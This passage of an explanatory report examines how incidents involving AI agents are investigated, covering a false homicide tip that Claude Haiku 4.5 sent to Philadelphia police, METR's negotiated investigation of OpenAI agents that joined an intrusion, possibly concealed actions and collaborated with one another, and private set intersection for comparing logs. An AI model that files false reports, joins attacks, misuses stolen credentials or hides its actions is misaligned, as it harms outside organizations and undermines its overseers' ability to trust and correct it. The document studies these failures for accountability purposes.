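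Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission can also demand documents and information from them under Article 91, and has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. These powers could help a public investigation, but they give an affected company no right to see the results.

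### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A developer that finds an incident late can also delay everyone else's investigation. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

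The tip carried a spam label, so it may have wasted little police time. If a detective had taken it seriously, the department could have spent weeks questioning people about an invented claim. The department called the delay unacceptable and said these cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

A long delay also makes it harder for an affected organization to check what the developer tells it. If a website keeps its server logs for 30 days, its logs from 18 July would be gone by 7 October. The organization could not use them to confirm that the agent had submitted only one tip, and would have to rely mainly on the developer's records. It would need the developer to provide the tip's text, the exact time it was submitted, the source address and any other requests from the same run.

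None of the state laws would have clearly required a report, since the tip injured nobody and created no obvious catastrophic risk. Shorter deadlines would not necessarily have helped, because they run from when the developer discovers the incident or has grounds to believe it happened, and a developer that does not look for such behaviour may never reach that point. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and the details later where a full report would interfere with the response. This approach would also suit affected organizations, which could save their logs as soon as they received the notice.

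### METR's access to OpenAI

No law gave METR access to OpenAI's records. The two organizations reached an agreement on 29 July, and the investigators started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. Two were METR employees and the third was a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR. They agreed to answer seven questions, about:

- the models involved
- their instructions
- the sequence of key actions
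- the agents' reasoning
- any attempts at concealment
- collaboration between agents
- whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour

Six of these resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post about such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the last one.

| Term | What METR received | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days at first, extended to six over three visits | METR could report gaps and return for more data |
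| Scope | Seven questions | It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned repairs |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | It did not examine the first message boards in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| Records | Data that OpenAI supplied, partly on request | It could not search OpenAI's systems itself |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack | It could not rerun most of the agents |
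| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | It could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | METR had to negotiate how to describe what was missing |
| Reasoning traces | At most thirty raw excerpts in the public report | It paraphrased others; its private report to OpenAI had over 100 |

The arrangement had advantages. METR published its findings 28 days after the agreement, while the Cyber Safety Review Board took more than seven months for the Microsoft case. A court might have taken months to decide which records OpenAI had to produce. METR also read raw reasoning that OpenAI does not normally show outsiders. OpenAI's researchers could explain confusing terms, and the company invited METR back when the first dataset proved inadequate.

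METR also states at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but METR could have used the same statement to warn them if it and OpenAI had failed to agree.

The main weakness was that OpenAI controlled what METR could ask. METR's report covers in detail why agents joined the attack, but has almost nothing on why OpenAI staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June. For that, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report. Because of the dates, METR also could not check whether agents had changed the message board in the days before OpenAI copied it.

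METR accepted no payment apart from the free credits, but it depends on good relations with AI companies. To its credit, it acknowledges in a footnote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced its drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason for this concern.

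The agreement also covered only OpenAI. METR had no similar access to Hugging Face, Modal or JFrog, so it could not compare OpenAI's transcripts with those companies' internal logs.

### An investigator with legal powers

Air accident investigators offer a different model. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, their purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. They also have an established way to work across borders. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the airline is based and where the aircraft was designed and built can each send a representative.

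The US National Transportation Safety Board can inspect records and issue subpoenas. It invites airlines and manufacturers to contribute technical experts but excludes their lawyers and insurers from the fact-finding. Parties to a lawsuit for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, although they can seek the underlying facts in other ways. This rule makes cooperation less risky for companies, but they can still be held liable.

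For the July intrusion, a similar body could have collected the transcripts from OpenAI, the sandbox logs from Modal and the platform logs from Hugging Face. It could have compared them directly and chosen its own dates and questions. Arnold and Llerena also favour investigative powers, because authorities often won't know which details they need until after a serious incident.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to compel Microsoft to cooperate, but Microsoft answered its questions. The board examined Microsoft's conduct and published severe criticism of it. METR's agreement did not allow METR to do the same for OpenAI. But the board depended on Microsoft's cooperation, and the government could easily end its work. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all of the board's members in January 2025.

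A compulsory system faces reasonable objections. Investigators would need rare technical skills, and a central store of transcripts and credentials would attract attackers. Companies might also record less if they expected an investigator to seize their logs, so the system would have to require them to keep records. Major air accidents are fairly rare, but agents could cause thousands of small incidents a year. Investigators would therefore have to select cases, such as those that involve several organizations or behaviour the developer cannot explain.

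Illinois will require a more limited form of access from 2028. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the material reasonably necessary to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public disclosure. Developers can require the auditor to work on their premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. Such restrictions protect secrets but make errors harder to correct, as METR found when it could no longer check the source of a quotation. The audits also examine general compliance and do not provide an investigator for organizations affected by an incident.

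The two approaches could work together. A company could invite in an organization such as METR in the first few days, when speed matters most, and a public investigator could later demand any records that METR's agreement with the company had left out. This power would be most useful with companies that have no reputation to protect or no interest in helping, because voluntary arrangements work worst with them.

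### Comparing records without revealing them

Firms A and D may want to know whether their records overlap before either hands them over. They can compare hashes of credentials, as long as the credentials are long and random. Hashing does not protect IPv4 addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a single graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Anyone who received the hashes could therefore recover the addresses.

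A keyed hash solves part of this problem. Firms A and D agree on a secret key and mix it into every hash, so an outsider cannot test guesses. But both firms have the key and could test guesses against each other's lists. They can avoid this by sending the hashes to a neutral holder, such as an industry security centre, instead of to each other. The holder does not get the key and reports only which hashes match. This fails if the holder cooperates with one of the firms, because together they could decode the other firm's list.

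With a method called private set intersection, the firms do not need a neutral holder. One version relies on the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose that a credential on both lists hashes to 5. Firm A's secret power is 3, firm D's is 7, and after each step they keep only the remainder after division by 23:

1. Firm A computes 5³ = 125, which leaves 10, and sends 10 to firm D.
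2. Firm D computes 10⁷, which leaves 14, and sends 14 back.
3. Firm D also computes 5⁷ from its own list, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to firm A.
4. Firm A computes 17³, which also leaves 14.

Firm A now knows that this credential is on both lists. If firm D's credential had hashed to 6 instead, the final result would have been 4, and the two would not have matched. With numbers this small, either firm could find the other's secret power by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly do this. Google's Password Checkup uses a related method to warn people about leaked passwords without learning which passwords they use.

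A firm can still abuse the system by adding guesses to its own list. Random keys are too hard to guess, but firm A could enter every possible address and learn all of firm D's. The firms should therefore limit the length of their lists. They also have to write each item identically. Times need rounding, for example to the nearest minute, and even then two clocks a second apart may round to different minutes.

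Private comparison also can't reliably prove that no connection exists. Firm A could leave an embarrassing credential off its list, and firm D would see only that nothing matched. Firm A could commit to its list beforehand by giving a neutral party a hash of it. An investigator with access to firm A's logs could later check whether the list was complete.

These methods require both organizations to already suspect a connection, and OpenAI and Hugging Face did not in mid-July. Without that suspicion, the organization whose credentials were stolen could replace them and then publish plain hashes of the old ones. If Hugging Face had done so on 16 July, OpenAI could have hashed the credentials in its agents' transcripts and looked for a match that day, four days before the companies made the connection. OpenAI would still have needed a reason to search its own records. Even after a match, each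 company would know only which records to ask the other for, and the other could still refuse.
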